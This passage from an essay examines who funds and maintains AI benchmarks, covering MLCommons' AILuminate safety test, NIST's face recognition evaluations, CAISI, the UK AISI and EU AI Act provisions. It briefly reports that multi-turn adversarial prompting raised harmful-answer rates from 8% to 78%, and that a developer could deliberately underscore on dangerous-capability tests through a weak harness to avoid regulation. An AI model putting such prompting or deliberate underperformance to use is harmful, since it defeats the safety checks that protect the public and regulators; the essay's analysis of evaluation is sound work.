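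MLPerf mainly compares hardware and the software that runs on it. Its training test measures how long a system takes to train a given model to a set level of accuracy. In the "closed" division everyone must use an equivalent model and method, while the "open" division allows more freedom. Companies submit their code and logs, and the other submitters examine them before MLCommons publishes the results. The consortium also replaces older models in the test with newer ones.

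AILuminate tests how chatbots respond to requests for harmful material. A working group open to anyone designed the benchmark and made decisions, such as which hazards to include, by consensus. Most participants were researchers and engineers. The group's three chairs came from Google, Stanford University and Eindhoven University of Technology, and the people named on the report include employees of Nvidia, Meta, Google, Intel and Qualcomm.

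The test covers 12 kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad financial advice. MLCommons hired three suppliers to write most of the prompts and drew two sets of 12,000 prompts at random from the same pool, with 1,000 per hazard in each. One set is for practice. Anyone can download a tenth of it, and developers can ask for the rest. The official set, which determines the grade, stays secret. A panel of AI models marks the answers, and MLCommons also keeps the details of the panel secret so that nobody can tailor a product to it.

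Grades depend mostly on a comparison with a reference score. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. The right-hand column below assumes a reference score of 2% unsafe answers.

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% unsafe | 0–12 |
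| Very Good | At most half the reference's rate | 13–120 |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference's rate | 121–359 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times but less than 3 times | 360–719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times | 720 or more |

The standard gets stricter without a vote when the reference improves. If the reference's rate of unsafe answers fell from 2% to 1%, a chatbot with 216 unsafe answers would drop from Good to Fair. But "Good" only means similar to the reference, so if the reference gave unsafe answers to 5% of the prompts, a chatbot with 840 unsafe answers would still be rated Good.

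Marking errors also affect the grades. The marking panel is designed to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems because the reference suffers from the same errors. Sharing the errors helps, but it also makes products look more alike. Suppose the reference is truly unsafe 1% of the time and a chatbot 2%, so the chatbot deserves a Fair. If the panel also flags 2% of safe answers, the measured rates are 2.98% and 3.96%. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.33, and the chatbot gets a Good.

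MLCommons has rules on how companies may use its results. The advertised product must have the same weights, instructions and safety features as the one tested. Anyone who quotes a result from an old version must label it obsolete and unfit for safety decisions. Companies that break the rules can lose the use of the trademark or be permanently banned. MLCommons can impose these penalties because it controls the name, a power that academics who publish open tests seldom use.

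The consortium also keeps a public list of ways its test could mislead people and what it has done about each. For instance, it forbids suppliers from selling the same prompts to others, but it had not searched the web for copies. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) explains that this work began as a list of problems with version 0.5, a 2024 trial release, and that MLCommons found many more while preparing version 1.0.

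### Whether a consortium solves both funding and neutrality

Supporters of consortia argue that companies will pay for a common test because they need one, and that rivals on the same committee will stop one another from rigging it. Members can sign a contract to share the cost, which addresses the prisoners' dilemma over the answer key. Companies also have a reason to join, because they must follow the consortium's rules and pay its charges to get their products on the official list.

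Rivalry also works well against cheating by a single member. If one chip maker submits a doubtful MLPerf result, its competitors have the engineers to find the fault and a commercial reason to look for it, both of which university reviewers usually lack.

Rivalry among members offers less protection against an easy test that most of them prefer, and pooled funding has the same weakness. If only two of ten developers have models that spot conflicting clauses well, the other eight can vote against adding questions about such clauses. Requiring a two-thirds majority to change the test would make it more stable, but any four members whose models do well on the old questions could then block their replacement.

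Some features of AILuminate suit the companies it grades. The test uses single prompts without follow-up and excludes expert attackers. In a study that MLCommons supported, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of harmful prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of adjustment. A chatbot with a good grade might therefore soon produce harmful answers for a persistent user. The grading formula also guarantees that at least two openly available models receive a grade of Good or better.

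These facts don't prove that developers weakened the test. Single questions are cheaper and easier to repeat, the consortium supported the study that exposed the gap, and no system was close to earning an Excellent when the test came out. Companies that wanted only good publicity would probably have written a safety test with a top grade that was easier to earn.

Money had a more visible effect on who appeared in the first results. MLCommons chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest, while sponsors could choose whether to be included. A sponsor could try the practice prompts and stay out if it expected a poor grade. Requiring every sponsor to take the official test would remove that choice.

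Consortia can also be slow, and their customers often have little say. The French version of AILuminate missed the first release, and the process had no public comment period. An open working group favours companies that can spare the staff to attend, as at Origo, the British insurance consortium. Reserving votes for users would help if the consortium also paid for their time.

AI benchmarks could adopt the audits, published configurations, advertising rules and fixed retirement dates used for computer benchmarks. They don't share the TPC's main advantage, which is that its members were measuring something fairly easy to define. A bank wants its transactions processed correctly, quickly and cheaply, and a faster machine processes more of them. Speed also has no maximum, so a test of it can outlast many generations of machines, while a test scored in percentages saturates far sooner. Results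 on TPC-C, which the council introduced in 1992, rose from under 100 transactions a minute to more than 700 million by 2020.

For AI models, a committee has to decide what counts as a right answer before it can audit anything, and even trained markers may not know. MLCommons asked psychiatrists at Stanford to review chatbots' answers about suicide and self-harm because they may recognise dangerous replies that an ordinary marker would pass. The psychiatrists developed a way to mark answers according to how suicidal the user seems, which MLCommons may adopt in a later version of its benchmark. The chip makers and software companies in the consortium needed outside experts for this work, even if they could have paid for it.

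## Governments as maintainers and benchmarks with legal weight

Testers of face recognition software rarely need outside experts to settle the right answer, because good identity records already show whether two photographs are of the same person. NIST, the US measurement institute, has tested this software since 2000. New companies were still entering its tests in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

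### How NIST tests face recognition

To enter, a company adapts its software to NIST's published interface, encrypts the software and sends it to NIST. NIST runs it on images the company never sees. Entry is free and open to developers worldwide, as NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* explains for the video test.

Developers send their software to NIST and never receive the questions, so they have no chance to record them. Truong and colleagues add that NIST often keeps its images secret even after a round of testing is over.

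NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016) allows one submission every four months on the main tests, so a company gets about three tries a year. With so few tries, a company gains very little by publishing only its luckiest result. For example, if three equally good versions each fail in about 0.25% of 100,000 searches, the standard error is 0.016 percentage points, and publishing only the best of the three would lower the reported failure rate by about 0.013 points.

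NIST reports how often face recognition software accepts the wrong person (a false match) and how often it rejects the right one (a false non-match). The software gives each pair of photographs a similarity score, and the buyer sets the threshold that a score must reach to count as a match. Suppose a low threshold accepts 1 impostor in 1,000 and rejects 1 genuine user in 200, while a high threshold accepts 1 impostor in 100,000 and rejects 1 genuine user in 50. A border agency might choose the high threshold and a phone maker the low one. Buyers can make this choice themselves because NIST reports both error rates instead of a single grade.

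In 2019 Romine, the director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, described the programme to Congress in *Use of Biometric Technologies at the Department of Homeland Security*. He reported that the 2018 round tested 127 algorithms from 39 companies and one university on 26 million police photographs of 12 million people. The best algorithms failed in about 0.25% of searches, mostly when the person had a facial injury or the first photograph was many years old. Romine had an obvious interest in praising his own agency's work, but NIST had published the results.

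The rankings do not appear to favour American companies. In July 2025, QazSmartVision, a company from Kazakhstan, led five categories of the identification test, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

### What made the tests possible and what they cost

The US government buys face recognition software and needs the results of NIST's test to decide where and how to deploy it. Companies that hope to sell to the government have a good reason to enter. NIST therefore didn't have to persuade competing vendors to pay for a test that others could use for free. But the government's needs also shape the test. Several of its categories involve police photographs, visas and border crossings, which are of limited use to a company that wants to sort family photos.

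The government also had the 26 million photographs, which the FBI supplied and police forces had already paid to take. Assembling such a collection would have been very expensive for a private tester, and probably illegal in many places. The people in the photographs hadn't volunteered for a software test, and budgets don't account for that burden on them.

The financial cost is hard to establish. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology*, a 2021 report from the audit office of the US Congress, reports about $500,000 for NIST's biometrics research and standards work in fiscal year 2020. The figure came from the Commerce Department, which had no separate budget for face recognition, and GAO did not verify it. It probably leaves out much of the cost, because the Justice and Homeland Security departments also had agreements with NIST for research and evaluation. The Justice Department spent $1.56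 million that year on biometrics research that included benchmarking with NIST, according to Biometric Update's *US federal agencies plan to increase facial recognition use, GAO report says*.

Even this test needs upkeep. In the summer of 2025, NIST closed its face and iris tests until 8 September to update its computers and add new datasets. A company with a new product had to wait, as Biometric Update reported.

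### What public bodies do for general AI models

General AI models are much harder for a government to test in this way. Developers seldom hand over the model itself, and no existing records contain the right answers to questions about legal advice. NIST is now trying its older method in narrower fields. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that only NIST supplies (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*).

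The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that began as the US AI Safety Institute, tests general models for risks to national security. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, because evaluators can't measure what a model knows about explosives if it refuses to discuss them. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI has been working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate models while keeping data confidential.

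CAISI also advises other agencies. In March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles much of federal purchasing, choose and interpret benchmarks. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the two agencies plan to write checklists for the rest of the government. In November the centre, by then apparently renamed CAISSI, asked for comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives someone with a task (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

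The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests leading models, and it gives away much of its software. In 2024 it released Inspect, an open-source harness. A user supplies the tasks, the steps the model should follow and a scoring rule, and Inspect runs the test and records what happened. Because it is free for anyone to use, Inspect is a clear example of a public good. But two testers using it can still get different scores if they choose different settings, and they still have to decide which tasks are worth running.

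The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and request access to the model, including its source code. CAISI and AISI, by contrast, depend on developers' consent. The AI Office buys some outside expertise, for example through its contract with METR.

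### Where the law relies on benchmarks

A benchmark has legal weight when its results affect what a company must do. The AI Act refers to benchmarks in several places but doesn't specify which one to use.

| Provision | What it does | Specific test? | Specific maintainer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1) | Requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No | No |
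| Article 15(2) | Tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, working with metrology and benchmarking authorities | No | No |
| Article 51(1) | Classes a model as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with tools that include benchmarks | No | No |
| Article 51(2) | Presumes such capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations | No, only an amount of computing | Not needed |
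| Article 51(3) | Lets the Commission change the thresholds and add to the benchmarks | No | The Commission could become one |
| Annex XIII | Lists benchmark results among the criteria for designating a model | No | No |
| Article 55(1) | Requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods | No | No |

Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. It requires an adequate level of accuracy but does not specify how to measure it, although *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the article as requiring benchmarking. The developer must state the accuracy level and the measure used in the system's instructions for use.

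The choice of measure can matter a great deal. If 5 in every 100 applicants are suitable, software that rejects everyone is 95% accurate but finds none of the suitable ones. European standards bodies can settle such details by writing technical standards, and the Act presumes that a system that follows the officially recognised ones complies with the law. Outsiders have also tried to turn the law's broad duties into technical tests. Deshmukh (2026), in *The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks*, gives the example of a framework called COMPL-AI. A good result on it may be useful to a developer, but regulators don't have to accept it.

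Article 51 classifies models by their capabilities, but the only number it sets is for the computing used in training. Unlike a benchmark, this threshold can't leak or saturate, and a company can estimate in advance whether it will cross it. However, computing is only an input, so a developer that finds a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold.

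Annex XIII lets the Commission consider factors such as the number of parameters, the training data, the number of users and benchmark results when it designates a model. It doesn't set a pass mark or a weight for any of them. This gives the Commission flexibility, but a developer can't calculate beforehand how a benchmark score would affect the decision.

Once a capability score can bring extra duties, a developer may prefer a low one. A company above the computing threshold can argue under Article 52 that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and poor results on dangerous tasks would support its case. It could get such results by using a weak harness. Changing the harness moved Claude Opus 4.5's score on SWE-bench Pro by almost 10 points, even though nobody was trying to lower it. A regulator that relies on a developer's own tests therefore needs to know how hard the developer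 tried to get a good score.

American state legislators have paid more attention to auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers, while California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public registry of AI auditors. A registry helps people identify auditors and report misconduct, but it doesn't determine what auditors should test. An audit requirement can also leave this open, so an auditor might test the model on a set of dangerous tasks or only check that the company followed its own safety plan. The second kind of audit can find broken promises without a benchmark, but a company with a weak plan could pass it.

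### How safety tests differ from capability tests

A company can usually leave a poor coding score out of its press release, but if the law requires a pass on a safety test, failing may delay the whole product. This makes a lenient tester much more valuable to the developer. In the earlier example, a testing company with $5 million of expected future profits could gain $300,000 by favouring a developer. If that gain rises to $2 million, the chance of discovery has to exceed 40%, instead of 6%, for honesty to be more profitable. This is a strong reason to stop developers from choosing their own testers. A government can do that by assigning the testers, even if it doesn't write the test questions.

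Models also often harm people who didn't buy them. A law firm that chooses a model bad at reading contracts bears the harm itself, but a hospital attacked by hackers using a model may never have bought that model. Suppose a better cybersecurity test would cost $10 million a year and prevent $50 million of harm, of which $5 million would fall on the developer's customers. Even if every customer paid as much as the test saved it, they would raise only $5 million, half the cost. Public funding or a levy on developers could pay for the test. This is a better argument for public money than the general result about underinvestment, because it holds even if no customer free-rides.

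Some safety test questions are dangerous to publish. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon may contain useful instructions, and the answer key would be even more dangerous. Maintainers therefore can't find errors the usual way, by letting outsiders read retired questions. Governments are well placed to keep such questions because they already have secure buildings, officials with security clearances and weapons experts, which most universities lack. Someone outside the testing team should still check the questions for errors.

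Governments can write these tests with companies. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, its first benchmark from a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The benchmark is meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. Scale AI has relevant experience, but it also sells training data and is partly owned by Meta, and a government partnership doesn't remove these conflicts of interest.

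The public may also treat a passing score as official approval. Suppose a chatbot gives no unsafe answers to 12,000 test prompts, the number in AILuminate's official set. By a standard statistical rule, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 12,000, or 1 in 4,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million similar requests a day would produce about 250 unsafe answers. The number could be higher if real users are more persistent than those the test simulates or ask about things it doesn't cover.

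An official seal would make this misunderstanding more likely, which is a reason for caution about government grades. The risk is smaller when the tester publishes error rates and lets others decide what is acceptable, as NIST does for face recognition. Someone still has to decide whether a dangerous model may be sold, but a regulator can do that separately and give reasons beyond one score.

The best reasons for governments to provide safety tests are that some questions are dangerous to publish and that an unsafe product can harm people who never bought it. Both reasons are weak for tests of coding or contract reading, where most questions are harmless and buyers bear much of the loss from a bad choice.

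### Political pressure

Governments are attractive as maintainers mainly because they can pay for tests that no customer would fund, they don't usually sell AI models, and they can require companies to take part, which no university or consortium can do.

But a government that pays for a test can also interfere with it. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he began to lead CAISI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department took down its announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins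 In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

CAISI continued testing for the government, but people outside government could no longer see the results. Some of the reasons may have been sound, since an assessment of a model's hacking skills could help attackers. But customers who relied on the reports lost access to them for reasons unrelated to their quality. OpenAI and other companies told officials that CAISI was important, which suggests that developers sometimes prefer a technical tester to security agencies whose decisions they find harder to predict.

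Political leaders can also change what a test measures. The General Services Administration's draft contract clause would let the government test AI systems for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chose. FedScoop could not establish whether the agency's work with CAISI would include such tests. A government may reasonably want neutral software for its own use, but officials from different parties would disagree about which answers are ideological. If the office that ran these tests also ran the country's main public benchmark, a new government could change which answers the benchmark counts as correct.

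NIST's face tests have been less exposed to this kind of pressure, probably because whether two photographs show the same person is not a political question. Fixed budgets and terms of office would give other testers some protection. So would a legal duty to publish, with dangerous details left out only if an independent reviewer approved.

### Access, money and speed

CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so a company can refuse to renew them or supply a less useful version of its model. Nobody is legally required to act on the test results either. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted them, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision.

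Funding also matters. Transformer reports that Britain's AISI has almost six times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff. The documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found but none that CAISI found. This suggests AISI gets more from its access, although CAISI may have reported classified findings that the companies couldn't publish. AISI has no regulatory powers either, so a well-funded tester can evidently be useful to developers without being able to compel them.

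Governments have a harder problem keeping up with AI progress. Scores on SWE-bench Pro more than tripled in eight months, and a legislature might need longer than that to amend a law that named the test. The AI Act avoids this by leaving the benchmarks open and letting the Commission add to them. An agency can move faster than a legislature, but it still has to hire experts at public-sector salaries and consult before it changes the rules. NIST kept its face tests useful for 26 years by adding harder images and new tasks, such as recognising people in masks, but the basic question stayed the same.

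In 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter* proposed that the government do less of this work itself. It recommends an American benchmarking hub at NIST or another agency. The hub's staff would keep a portfolio of important benchmarks, coordinate testing across agencies and report regularly to policymakers. Outside organisations would contribute the expertise, under a public-private model like the one the National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA use to fund AI research.

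The foundation makes benchmarks and could benefit from such a programme. Still, the proposal deals well with slow updates, because the hub could fund a different team to replace a saturated test. It deals less well with political pressure. Officials couldn't edit a nonprofit's answer key, but they could decline to renew its grant, so the testers would need funding for several years at a time. The testers would also need the government's help to access unreleased models.

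Some professions don't have to wait for a national hub. In 2024 Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools gave false or misleadingly sourced answers to 17% to 33% of queries, although the companies claimed to have largely avoided such errors. The researchers called for public benchmarking of legal AI. Lawyers could get that from a bar association instead of a government, if the association published its results and the vendors' licences allowed the tests. A court system that buys these tools would also have a reason to contribute, as American agencies did for face recognition.

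### Whose standards a public test would use

A government that pays for a benchmark will naturally test what matters to its own citizens. Deshmukh, writing for the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argues that countries need "evaluation sovereignty", meaning their own institutions that can design and check tests. She points to studies from India that found stereotypes about caste and religion which Western fairness tests measure poorly. A model could therefore score well on those tests and still insult Indian users. But a government could also use a benchmark to promote its own ideology, as Deshmukh fears China might.

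*On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for Latin America. Public institutions there mostly buy AI systems built elsewhere and have to rely on the sellers' claims. A model trained on European and North American crop images, for example, may confidently misidentify a pest on a Colombian coffee farm. A tool that summarises legal documents well in the United States may get the procedure wrong in an Argentine civil case. The paper proposes LatamBoard, an open website where universities, companies and public bodies can publish tests by task, subject and language variety, so that Chilean and Colombian Spanish can have separate tests.

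Three of the paper's four authors work at SURUS, the organisation behind the proposal, but the need they describe is plausible. A good medical test requires a doctor to say what is correct, an engineer to encode it, a statistician to choose a fair sample and a software developer to keep it running. The main obstacle is that few people can do all four jobs, so the authors want tools that would let the doctor write a test without the others.

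The proposal is weaker on maintenance. It promises tests that contributors build once and users run forever, which is unrealistic when the questions are public and developers can train on them. The paper concedes that contamination is unsolved and that there is no agreement on who will maintain the tests or pay for the computing. Recognition may persuade a university to contribute a test, but it probably won't fund corrections to the answers five years later. Regional governments are obvious candidates to fund this work. They could share the cost of a Spanish-language medical test and pay separately for tests of their own laws.

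Branford and Kraft's more basic objection is that benchmarks strengthen whoever already has power in AI. Wealthy companies and elite universities create most of the popular tests, and other researchers have to do well on them to get noticed. The companies are also best able to turn the resulting improvements into products. A researcher who works on a less common language may do excellent work that no prominent test rewards. Borrowing from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, they call this a structural injustice, one that can arise from ordinary decisions by people who intend no harm. They consider it avoidable because the most powerful organisations could change the system.

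One of their examples shows how a company's product can become a standard. Many researchers measure offensive language with the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, which gets its scores from Perspective, a free service run by Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective's judgements have known biases, and the service is due to close, so researchers will lose the tool that scored many of their results. A public maintainer could at least have promised to keep an archived version running. But an official test with the same biases might have been even harder to challenge, because companies would have had to use it.

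NIST's face tests are partly a counterexample. Free entry and hidden images allowed a little-known company from Kazakhstan to beat much larger rivals, and without a common test few buyers would have had reason to believe its claims. Branford and Kraft could reply that American police and border agencies set the terms of the test, and that the people whose faces the software searches had no say in them. The tests can treat vendors fairly even if the choice of what to test was unfair to others.

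They want regulators to provide places where affected people can debate and challenge evaluations, and to rely on repeated tests of particular uses instead of one general score. For software that sorts job applications, this might mean that applicants, employers and unions help decide which errors matter most. The process would be slow and expensive, and results from different places would be harder to compare. It would also do little to improve a test of chemical weapons knowledge, where most of the public can't see the questions and the correct answers don't vary between countries.
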